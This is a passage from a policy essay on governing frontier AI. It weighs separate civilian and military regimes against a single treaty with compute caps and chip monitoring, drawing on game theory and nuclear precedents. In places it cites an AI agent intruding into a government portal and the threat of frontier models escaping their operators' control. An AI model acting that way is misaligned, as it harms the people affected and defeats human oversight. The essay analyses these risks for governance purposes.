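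Goodwill alone does not produce a working system for reporting incidents. Australia, a US ally, learned of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into its Medicare portal only about three months later. A similar delay between the United States and China would be more dangerous, so shared reporting procedures are among the more useful things a civilian regime could provide.

**Companies lead the development of AI.** This premise has held up best. Even the NSA's reported hacking work depends on a commercial model. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and they expect the contractors to add frontier models to existing military tools.

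Companies' lead in AI development was supposed to be a reason to deal with civilian AI first, on the assumption that military AI was a separate problem that would come later. By 2026, the most advanced civilian models were also becoming the most advanced military ones. A rule on how companies train models would now affect military AI more than Trager and colleagues could have expected in 2023, so defence ministries have more reason to resist it.

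**Regulators can act during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty.** Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have liability rules and licensing, or something close to it. They wanted a summit to start the process and governments to agree on the regime's structure within six months. More than three years later, governments have not created an IAIO. The UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue can inform governments about AI, but neither can certify a regulator or restrict trade.

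National regulation has moved faster, though unevenly. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that place duties on frontier developers. But the US federal government, which would have to lead any scheme covering most of these developers, has relied on voluntary commitments. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory licensing, so the IAIO could not certify the United States under standards that required a licence.

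Arms control has done worse than civilian regulation, though civilian regulation has also been much slower than its supporters hoped. The long-running talks on autonomous weapons have still not produced a binding limit. Fujimoto and Benz report that New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### What the arms-control track would contain

Supporters of separation still need to explain how military AI should be governed. Lamberth and Scharre consider banning all military AI as unrealistic as banning industrialisation would have been in the nineteenth century. They look for particular military uses that states might agree to limit, and judge the chances of success by two conditions.

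The first condition is desirability. A state weighs a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Military value usually matters more. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their far more destructive arsenals because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to them.

The other condition is feasibility, which depends on four things:

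- whether the parties agree on a clear limit;
- whether they can control their own forces well enough to keep to it;
- whether they can verify that others comply; and
- how many countries have to take part.

Several historical agreements failed on one of these points. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters at Ypres without technically breaking the ban. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A limit on military AI could fail in the same way if an autonomous weapon broke it by accident, and the other side might not believe it was an accident.

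According to Lamberth and Scharre, it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding, because states mostly comply for fear that their rivals will respond in kind to a violation. Informal agreements are therefore more useful than they may seem, but a treaty offers little protection once one side has broken it.

The suggested limits are modest. States could ban all small armed drones, since inspectors can see a drone's size and weapons but not how intelligent its software is. They could also agree on rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels, modeled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

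Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues want distinct rules for AI-powered weapons, partly to protect civilian research (*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, 2025). They fear that governments will restrict publications, travel and software exchange because so much civilian AI is easy to adapt for war. Clear rules for the weapons might reduce the pressure to control the research behind them.

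The proposed rules would apply to a system that meets two criteria. First, it must need modern AI methods to function, in a way that creates risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar terrain. Second, at least one of its AI functions must contribute to decisions about lethal force with some autonomy, even if a human supervises it. These criteria cover many systems that the usual definition of autonomous weapons leaves out, including software that only advises a commander.

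Simmons-Edler and colleagues make five proposals:

1. Ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, and ban or tightly restrict its use for advice on nuclear strategy.
2. Set up a voluntary international consortium to develop standards for testing AI weapons, while each government tests its own.
3. Ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers.
4. Clarify when civilian models, data centres and researchers become lawful military targets because armed forces use their work.
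5. Have universities and companies publish rules that keep civilian research separate from military work, and disclose military funding.

Under both the consortium and the IAIO, each government would do its own testing, so none would have to show its weapons to a rival. The IAIO would check whether national regulators were competent, whereas members of the consortium might have to trust each other's test results unless they agreed to audits. The proposal on targeting shows a risk that separate regulation does not remove. If an army runs its planning software in a commercial data centre that also serves hospitals, an enemy might attack the building even if the army and the hospitals have different regulators.

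Lamberth and Scharre's conditions suggest that some of these limits would be much easier to agree than others:

| Proposed limit | What makes agreement easier | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| No small armed drones | Others can see the size and weapons | Armed forces already rely on them |
| Rules for autonomous ships near other vessels | Other crews can observe the behaviour | A software update can change it quickly |
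| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | The danger is extreme and few countries have to agree | Rivals cannot see the software in a command centre |
| No AI that gives orders to soldiers | The benefits are still unproven | A human officer could simply pass on the AI's orders |

None of these proposals covers offensive hacking, which would do badly on most of the conditions. It has high military value, many states can do it, and a rival cannot count the models an intelligence agency uses for it. The NSA's reported work with Mythos would therefore be among the last uses an agreement would cover.

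Some scholars doubt that arms control for AI will produce much. Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, which most of them understand as a system that performs a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian applications are closely integrated and often work in the same way. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's armed forces and economy.

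This supports the decision not to wait for arms control, but it also weakens the case for a separate civilian regime. If inspectors cannot tell military and civilian applications apart, regulators will have trouble knowing where their authority ends. Vaynman and Volpe therefore want leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" that would make military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. Governments and companies would then have to create the separation that Trager and colleagues assume.

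### Would safety cooperation strengthen a rival?

Perhaps the most serious objection to a shared civilian regime is that it could help a rival's armed forces. Inspectors and officials might learn training methods or other technical secrets, and hackers might steal the records regulators collect. Trager and colleagues write that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets, and they expect similar attempts with AI.

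Safety standards themselves can also reveal information. Suppose a US company discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation. The IAIO would need to lower its compute threshold, since developers could now build a dangerous model with far fewer operations. But engineers in China would learn from a sudden reduction that such a method exists, and might look for it.

Trager and colleagues reply that much safety work requires no such secrets. Regulators can test whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how its developer trained it. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already run related tests on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator can also estimate how efficient training has become from the computation used and the model's test scores, without seeing the algorithm.

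For more sensitive information, they propose several precautions. A government could recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining the technical reason, or keep a discovery to itself until it had begun to spread. The IAIO could also copy how the IAEA handles intelligence reports. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to consider such reports, but showed them only to a few staff who had signed non-disclosure agreements. Research by Allison Carnegie, a co-author of the paper, and Austin Carson suggests that governments shared more intelligence as a result.

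Trager and colleagues admit that these precautions would not solve the whole problem. Countries with the most advanced models would probably still withhold some information that could make everyone safer. An unexplained standard is also less persuasive, especially from a rival that might benefit from slowing others down.

The precautions deal with leaks, but sharing can strengthen a rival even when nothing leaks. A method that keeps an AI agent within its instructions would help a hospital, but also an intelligence service that wants an agent to break into one network without disturbing others. A government that shares the method with another country's hospital regulator cannot be sure that that country's intelligence service will never see it.

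Even so, a country may be better off if its rival's systems are more reliable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. Soldiers across the border would benefit if the rival had tested the system better. But the same tests might make the rival's weapons more effective in a war, so a government has to weigh a lower risk of accidental conflict against greater danger in a deliberate one.

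Rivals can share some kinds of safety knowledge more easily than others. Accident reports, ways of protecting weights from criminals, and tests for whether a model helps terrorists would give a foreign army little to use against the country that shared them. Training methods that make agents more dependable and techniques for drawing out a model's hidden capabilities are riskier to share. A civilian regime could start with accident reports and tests for misuse, and let each government decide what else to disclose.

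## The case for one binding regime that includes the military

Supporters of a single regime argue that the danger comes from the model, regardless of who owns it. If a frontier model can escape its operators' control, it can escape from an army's data centre as well as a company's and do the same harm to other people. A treaty that bound companies but exempted armed forces would leave that danger in place. Supporters therefore want governments to limit how capable any model may become, including models that governments train themselves.

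Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* defends this view by distinguishing tools from agents. International security rests on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons, so it makes sense to ask who holds a weapon and what they want. Artificial superintelligence, a system much more capable than people at practically every mental task, would pursue its own objectives, so its owner's intentions would matter far less. This is the older meaning of "superintelligence", a word that President Trump's order of September 2026 applies to AI in general.

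This argument is much stronger for loss of control than for the other dangers. The danger from a model that is good at finding software flaws depends heavily on whether a hospital, a gang or the NSA is running it. A government that worries mainly about hackers may therefore reasonably want rules about users. It would accept the same limits for its armed forces as for its companies only if it believed that no owner could reliably control the models developers will soon build.

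### The atomic plans of 1946

American officials reached a similar conclusion about atomic energy in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report observed that its peaceful and military uses require many of the same steps. A country could mine uranium, build reactors and learn to extract plutonium for peaceful reasons, and by then it would be close to having a bomb. The report came from a committee on international control chaired by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal led the committee's consultants, who included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

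The consultants therefore rejected the simplest solution, in which states would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of plants that looked much the same whether they were meant for peaceful or military use, and the governments running them had a motive to deceive. The report instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Nations could do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes, under licence.

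Under this plan, a government that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever the uranium was for, so nobody would have to prove what it intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants on its territory, and the others would have time to respond to a seizure.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to avoid them. The United States would give up its bombs only when the control system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards, with the veto intact.

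In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while only the United States had the bomb. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its monopoly before anyone could check the Soviet programme. Stalin had already made a bomb a priority in 1945, so he might not have accepted any version. The overlap between peaceful and military work was a good reason for international control, but it also made control much harder to accept, because the Authority would have had to intervene deeply in each country's industry.

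Nuclear diplomats later found a more practical boundary. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. They find no comparable step separating civilian from military AI. AI is also more widely spread than nuclear technology, with companies building 51 notable models in 2023 and governments building two. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should concentrate on norms of behaviour. Supporters of a single regime argue instead that if nobody can find a line between civilian and military AI, the limit has to apply to both. They say governments can enforce it through advanced chips, the one input about as scarce as uranium.

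### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) was an early attempt to write such a limit into a treaty. A much longer one followed from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades.

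Article I forbids each party to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and requires it to stop anyone else in its jurisdiction from doing so. The duty falls on the state itself, so a defence ministry's project would violate it just as a company's would. Scher and colleagues name secret state-backed projects in member countries as one of the main threats to the agreement.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the working limits concern computation and chips:

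| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Only in monitored facilities |

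Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to train models with more than 10^24 operations, whereas this draft would ban such training. According to Scher and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

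Intention would not matter, as with uranium mines in 1946. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a general could not defend a forbidden training run by saying that the model was only for logistics.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most individuals would spend, and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At full speed they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore break the rules only very slowly, or by linking several small clusters. To prevent such linking, the draft counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast connection or work together on a task.

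Governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues propose that owners report them, while intelligence and law-enforcement agencies trace sales, monitor electricity use and listen to whistleblowers. Factories would account for new chips, which is feasible because few companies can make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, to check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some inspections. How well these measures would work and what secrets they would expose are separate questions.

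An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections of sites where a party suspects a violation. The council would need consensus for any proactive decision. If this rule covers inspections, either country could block one on its own territory, the kind of protection Baruch wanted to abolish. The other country could still use satellites and spies, which the draft expressly allows, and could leave the agreement if it did not like what it found.

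The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues regret but consider unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, too few for the treaty to require monitoring. Inspectors would therefore interview researchers and check that approved training runs contained no new methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because few people have the skills to do such research, probably thousands or tens of thousands, though it would still put a whole scientific field under government supervision.

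States outside the agreement would not receive AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of these states tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. That wording seems to allow sabotage and perhaps force.

The agreement would bind armed forces without disarming them. The NSA could probably keep using its current version of Mythos, and could adapt it with up to 10^23 operations of further training. But unless it used very few chips, it would have to run the model where inspectors could monitor what the chips were doing. US intelligence officials might find this monitoring harder to accept than the ban on more capable models. The agreement would give China little protection against existing hacking tools.

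Scher and colleagues acknowledge this kind of gap. Their rules concentrate on training, and if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also need to control who runs it, which would be more intrusive. They also admit that no one knows how much training makes a model dangerous and that political support for the agreement does not yet exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, and expect governments to spread the provisions over several treaties in practice. It would still be a single regime because the same limits would apply to everyone.

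### When restraint is rational

Governments that think they can win the race will not sign such an agreement out of fear for humanity alone. The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly address this problem in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the first half of an essay for Just Security, an online forum on law and national security. They argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

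A simple game can show what this claim requires. The numbers are invented and do not come from Martin and Kelly. Each of two countries either races or restrains itself. A catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 100. Its probability is zero if both restrain themselves, 5% if one races and 8% if both do, because rivals in a close race take fewer precautions. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss. If both race, they are equally likely to win, so each country's expected gain from the prize is zero and only the risk of catastrophe remains.

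| | If winning is worth 10 | If winning is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races and the other does not | 5 for the racer, −15 for the other | −1 for the racer, −9 for the other |
| Both race | −8 each | −8 each |

If winning is worth 10, Washington should race whatever Beijing does. Racing earns it 5 instead of 0 if Beijing holds back, and limits its loss to 8 instead of 15 if Beijing races. Beijing reasons the same way, so both race and lose 8, although both could have had 0 by holding back. This fits the standard definition of a prisoner's dilemma, as given in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong: racing is always the better choice for each player, yet both would prefer that neither raced.

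If winning is worth only 4, a country that races alone loses 1, because its expected loss from a catastrophe is 5. Each side now does best to hold back as long as the other does. But if Beijing races, Washington still does slightly better by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. With these numbers, a country does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

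The outcome therefore depends on whether winning is worth more than the danger of racing. Here the dividing line is 5, the expected loss from catastrophe when one country races. If winning is worth less than 3, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because joining in would add more danger than winning is worth. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds in a game like this one only if winning is worth less than 5, and between 3 and 5 it also requires trust or proof that the rival is holding back. Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that developers' work can be limited in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

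The players in this game are states, so a secret military programme counts as racing. An agreement that stopped OpenAI and DeepSeek from training larger models but left both countries' militaries free to do so would not move the countries into the top row.

Experts disagree about how much a country would gain by winning the AI race. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. If he is right, the winner still could not safely attack its rival, so it would gain less by winning. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers the opposite possibility, that a large enough lead gives lasting and decisive superiority. The leader would then have no reason to accept even monitoring, because any warning this gave its rival would reduce its advantage.

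Governments act on what they believe they would gain by winning the AI race, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. A treaty's supporters can do little to change the actual gains, so they have to persuade leaders that they overestimate the gains from winning or underestimate the danger of racing.

Other models are less encouraging. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation between the United States and China would bring the highest economic growth, but that each country would choose to sabotage the other in a game played once. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. They then choose repeatedly whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until one reaches artificial general intelligence. Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating,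 because the cheater would suffer too, but only the chance of detection deters a state that would cheat to get there first.

Deterrence also weakens over time in the RAND model. When both sides think the goal is close, a side that cheats expects to finish before anyone can punish it, so an agreement signed late is worth less than one signed early. Domestic regulation also has a military purpose in the model, because a government that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that they have stopped. The same presumably applies to a government whose regulator is not allowed into its defence laboratories.

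### The 2026 calls to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026 people who build frontier models began asking to slow down. "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: independent evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Employees of AI companies also signed an open letter asking governments to pace frontier development.

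Pacing is much milder than the halt that Scher and colleagues want. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and other analysts connected with the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responds to the employees' letter with its own design. The government would define when the automation of AI research becomes severely dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. The analysts are not certain that even this would do more good than harm.

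Amodei's proposed steps are mostly for companies, and none specifically requires limits on military programmes. Global cooperation could include such limits if governments wanted it to. Pacing would still affect the armed forces indirectly, since they depend on commercial models such as Mythos. If Anthropic slowed down, the NSA would receive new models more slowly. This effect would disappear if the Pentagon trained frontier models itself while the companies waited.

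Amodei's reasoning also differs from the case for a single regime. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes his view that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible, whereas under the MIRI draft the United States would give up its lead.

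How tightly the lead limits pacing depends on how Chinese companies make progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the US companies so closely. Limits on American computing power or research methods would use up part of the lead, but probably not all of it. On this view, the United States could slow its companies without a treaty, but it could not stay far below China's pace for the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind.

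### Can unequal powers agree?

The United States is ahead of China in AI, and critics doubt that a leader and a follower can agree to stop. Mahmood argues that every bilateral agreement on strategic arms was either between countries that were already roughly equal or followed one side's decision that it could not win and should accept a disadvantage. SALT II, START and New START set equal limits on nuclear arms for Washington and Moscow, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did the same for missile defences. He knows of no case in which a leader gave up its overall advantage. The failure of the Baruch Plan negotiations, held while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, supports his argument.

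The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial answer. It limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. Japan accepted, partly because it could not afford to outbuild the Americans, so the treaty fits Mahmood's exception for a country that expects to lose. But Japan resented the ratio and withdrew at the end of 1936, which suggests that an agreement between unequal powers may last only as long as the weaker one sees no better prospect.

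It is also unclear how far ahead of China the United States is. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models are about six months behind the American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race for a powerful military technology is. That argument is stronger if the race is measured by models, where the two countries are fairly close, than if it is measured by chips.

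A cap on training would set the same ceiling for the United States and China, as the warhead treaties did, but each country would keep its chips. If the agreement collapsed, the United States could resume training with much more computing power than China. This should reassure the United States, but it would worry China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal.

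Mahmood reports that US policymakers want to extend their lead to as much as two years before they negotiate, hoping that China will then prefer an early deal to a worse one later. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. A government that waits for a comfortable lead may therefore never start talks. Waiting also makes verification harder, since more chips will be in circulation and governments may have built secret facilities by then.

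Leaders currently show little interest in a binding limit. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, says that China has already rejected slowing down and that the United States could not verify China's promises anyway, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Jeremie Harris, who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a "non-starter" for this reason in an interview with Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal directly, but only after an AI accident has killed many people. If he is right, the useful work now is to prepare the text of an agreement and the means of verifying compliance, which is how Scher and colleagues describe their purpose.

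### What a halt would cost

A limit that applies to everyone also stops work that has nothing to do with war. Patients would wait longer, perhaps by decades, for any treatment that a more capable general model would have helped researchers find. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice such benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It would also give governments new powers to watch researchers and data centres, which an authoritarian leader could abuse. They argue that superintelligence would pose a worse risk of abuse, since between one and ten people might control it.

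They reply that the halt would be narrow enough to preserve many of AI's benefits. Hospitals could keep using existing models, companies could build new products on them, and developers could continue to train specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars. Much of the economic value of current AI has yet to reach users, so progress might continue for several years even if the models stopped improving. The longer the halt lasted, though, the less these gains would make up for the lost benefits of models that were never trained.

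The case also depends on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the risk of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of responding researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% gave a lower figure, and all these estimates are opinions about an event without precedent.

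Even if the 10% figure is right, the treaty's benefit is only the part of that risk it would remove. The risk might fall only to 8%, for example, if a secret programme could still succeed or researchers made little progress on safety during the halt. With human extinction at stake, that two-point reduction could still justify very large sacrifices. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would probably see little reason to let Chinese inspectors into an American intelligence agency's data centre.

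## The case for two linked regimes, with nuclear, chemical and aviation precedents

Governments could also have both regimes. A regulator would oversee companies' models, diplomats would negotiate limits on military AI, and a few shared rules would connect their work. Like Trager and colleagues, supporters of this approach do not want civilian safety to wait for arms control, but they doubt that drawing a line between civilian and military AI will be enough to keep them separate. They therefore want rules for cases that involve both, such as chip shipments, a company's model that an army adopts, or an accident in a military system that harms civilians.

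Nuclear energy, chemistry, biology and aviation have had civilian rules alongside military limits or exclusions for decades. The links between the two vary widely in strength.

### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions for frontier AI. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, bases much of their design on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

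| Institution | What it would do | Whom it would bind | What it would pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| National frontier regulation | Assess large training runs in advance, set security rules, audit data centres and eventually approve releases | Companies | Evidence that a country's companies follow the rules |
| International AI Agency (IAIA) | Set common standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI | Member states and, through them, companies and data centres | A finding on whether each country complies |
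| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop exports of large numbers of advanced chips to countries that do not comply | States that take part, above all those that make the chips | Chips, for countries that comply |
| US-led allied partnership | Train frontier models in a joint project of governments and companies | The United States, its allies and partner companies | Models, for licensed organisations in member countries |

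The plan relies on control of the chip supply for enforcement. Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates wanted to build a data centre for frontier training. The Emirates would need a law on frontier AI, and the IAIA would have to find that the country met its standards, before Nvidia could sell the company a large number of its best chips. A country that later broke the rules would keep its old chips but could not buy the next generation, and Belfield expects chips to become outdated within years or even months. The agreement would need few members to work, because the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

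Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would judge only whether countries regulate AI properly. The agency Belfield proposed would also monitor companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them on site.

Belfield calls the agency's standards "safeguards", but they would not do the job of nuclear safeguards, which check that governments do not divert civilian material to weapons. The IAEA's statute also requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". Belfield quotes this duty but gives the IAIA a different one, to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI unsafely or insecurely. An army that trained a hacking model in a well-guarded data centre could meet that standard.

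The plan therefore connects safety regulation to non-proliferation and leaves arms control mostly for later. Belfield suggests that rivals might one day inspect the allied partnership, and mentions "a new START for AI" as a possible fifth institution, named after the treaties that limited US and Russian nuclear arms. He thinks the partnership would make such an agreement easier, because a large training run would be harder to hide if several governments knew when it began, and those governments could show edited test results to China.

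China might not find this reassuring. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help fund. He expects China to stay outside the IAIA, and he would exclude it from the partnership because of the risk of espionage. He ranks the partnership above private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and peacefulness, but last on feasibility.

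Belfield published the plan in September 2024, while Executive Order 14110 was still in force. Under today's voluntary federal rules, the United States itself might not pass the IAIA's test. Washington has also since relaxed its controls on some chips for China, which weakens the incentive, because a buyer who can get chips through a trade deal has less reason to accept inspectors in return for them.

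Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to develop, as the nuclear ones did. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after the agency was founded. He also argues that governments can monitor the expensive chips and large amounts of electricity needed to train a model, in answer to the objection that inspectors cannot examine software as they examine uranium.

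### Nuclear safety and nuclear safeguards

Governments negotiated the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It requires each party to take the legal and administrative steps needed to meet its duties and to report on them before regular review meetings. Its definitions limit it to land-based civilian power plants, which excludes submarine reactors and reactors that make plutonium for weapons. The convention doesn't provide for inspectors or penalties. The IAEA's safety standards are also mostly advisory, and a state has to follow them only in work that the agency supports.

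Safeguards are much stricter. Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must accept them for all its nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. Defense News' *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024) reports that material under safeguards had grown by 25% in a decade, and that the IAEA was using machine learning to pick out suspicious events in its video recordings. The inspectors do not judge whether a plant is safe, so a dangerous reactor could pass every safeguards inspection.

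States accepted binding inspections to guard against military use of nuclear technology, but only a review by other governments for safety, probably because they feared a neighbour's secret bomb more than a neighbour's nuclear accident. Supporters of civilian AI rules usually expect the opposite, that safety will be easier to agree on.

However, the NPT does not require the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to accept safeguards. Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) includes these treaties among five case studies of security agreements with lessons for AI. Under the first START treaty, each country could keep inspectors outside some of the other's missile facilities day and night. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges.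 Russia stopped these inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine.

The IAEA kept inspecting civilian material in other countries throughout this dispute. If one organisation and one treaty had covered both warheads and power plants, Russia's withdrawal could have damaged civilian inspections as well as arms control. This is a practical argument for keeping the regimes legally separate even where they exchange information.

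Trade connects nuclear energy to non-proliferation. Under Article III of the NPT, members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only if the material will be under safeguards. Klyman and Piliero describe how the United States goes further in its energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

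India showed what could happen without inspections. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, both on India's promise of peaceful use. In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from this reactor, calling the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never joined the NPT, so it had no general duty to accept safeguards. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for future sales.

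Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspectors, who regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad but concentrated on the material Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites, and had done some of the work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which requires states that accept it to declare their uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and production of enrichment equipment as well. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test dust for traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary, so even the state with the most to hide can refuse it.

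Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran's secret nuclear work also came to light from outside the inspection system, when an Iranian opposition group revealed it in 2002. The IAEA then inspected the sites and reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and allow more inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, after which Iran gradually stopped complying. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA could report what it found but could not make Iran or the United States keep the agreement.

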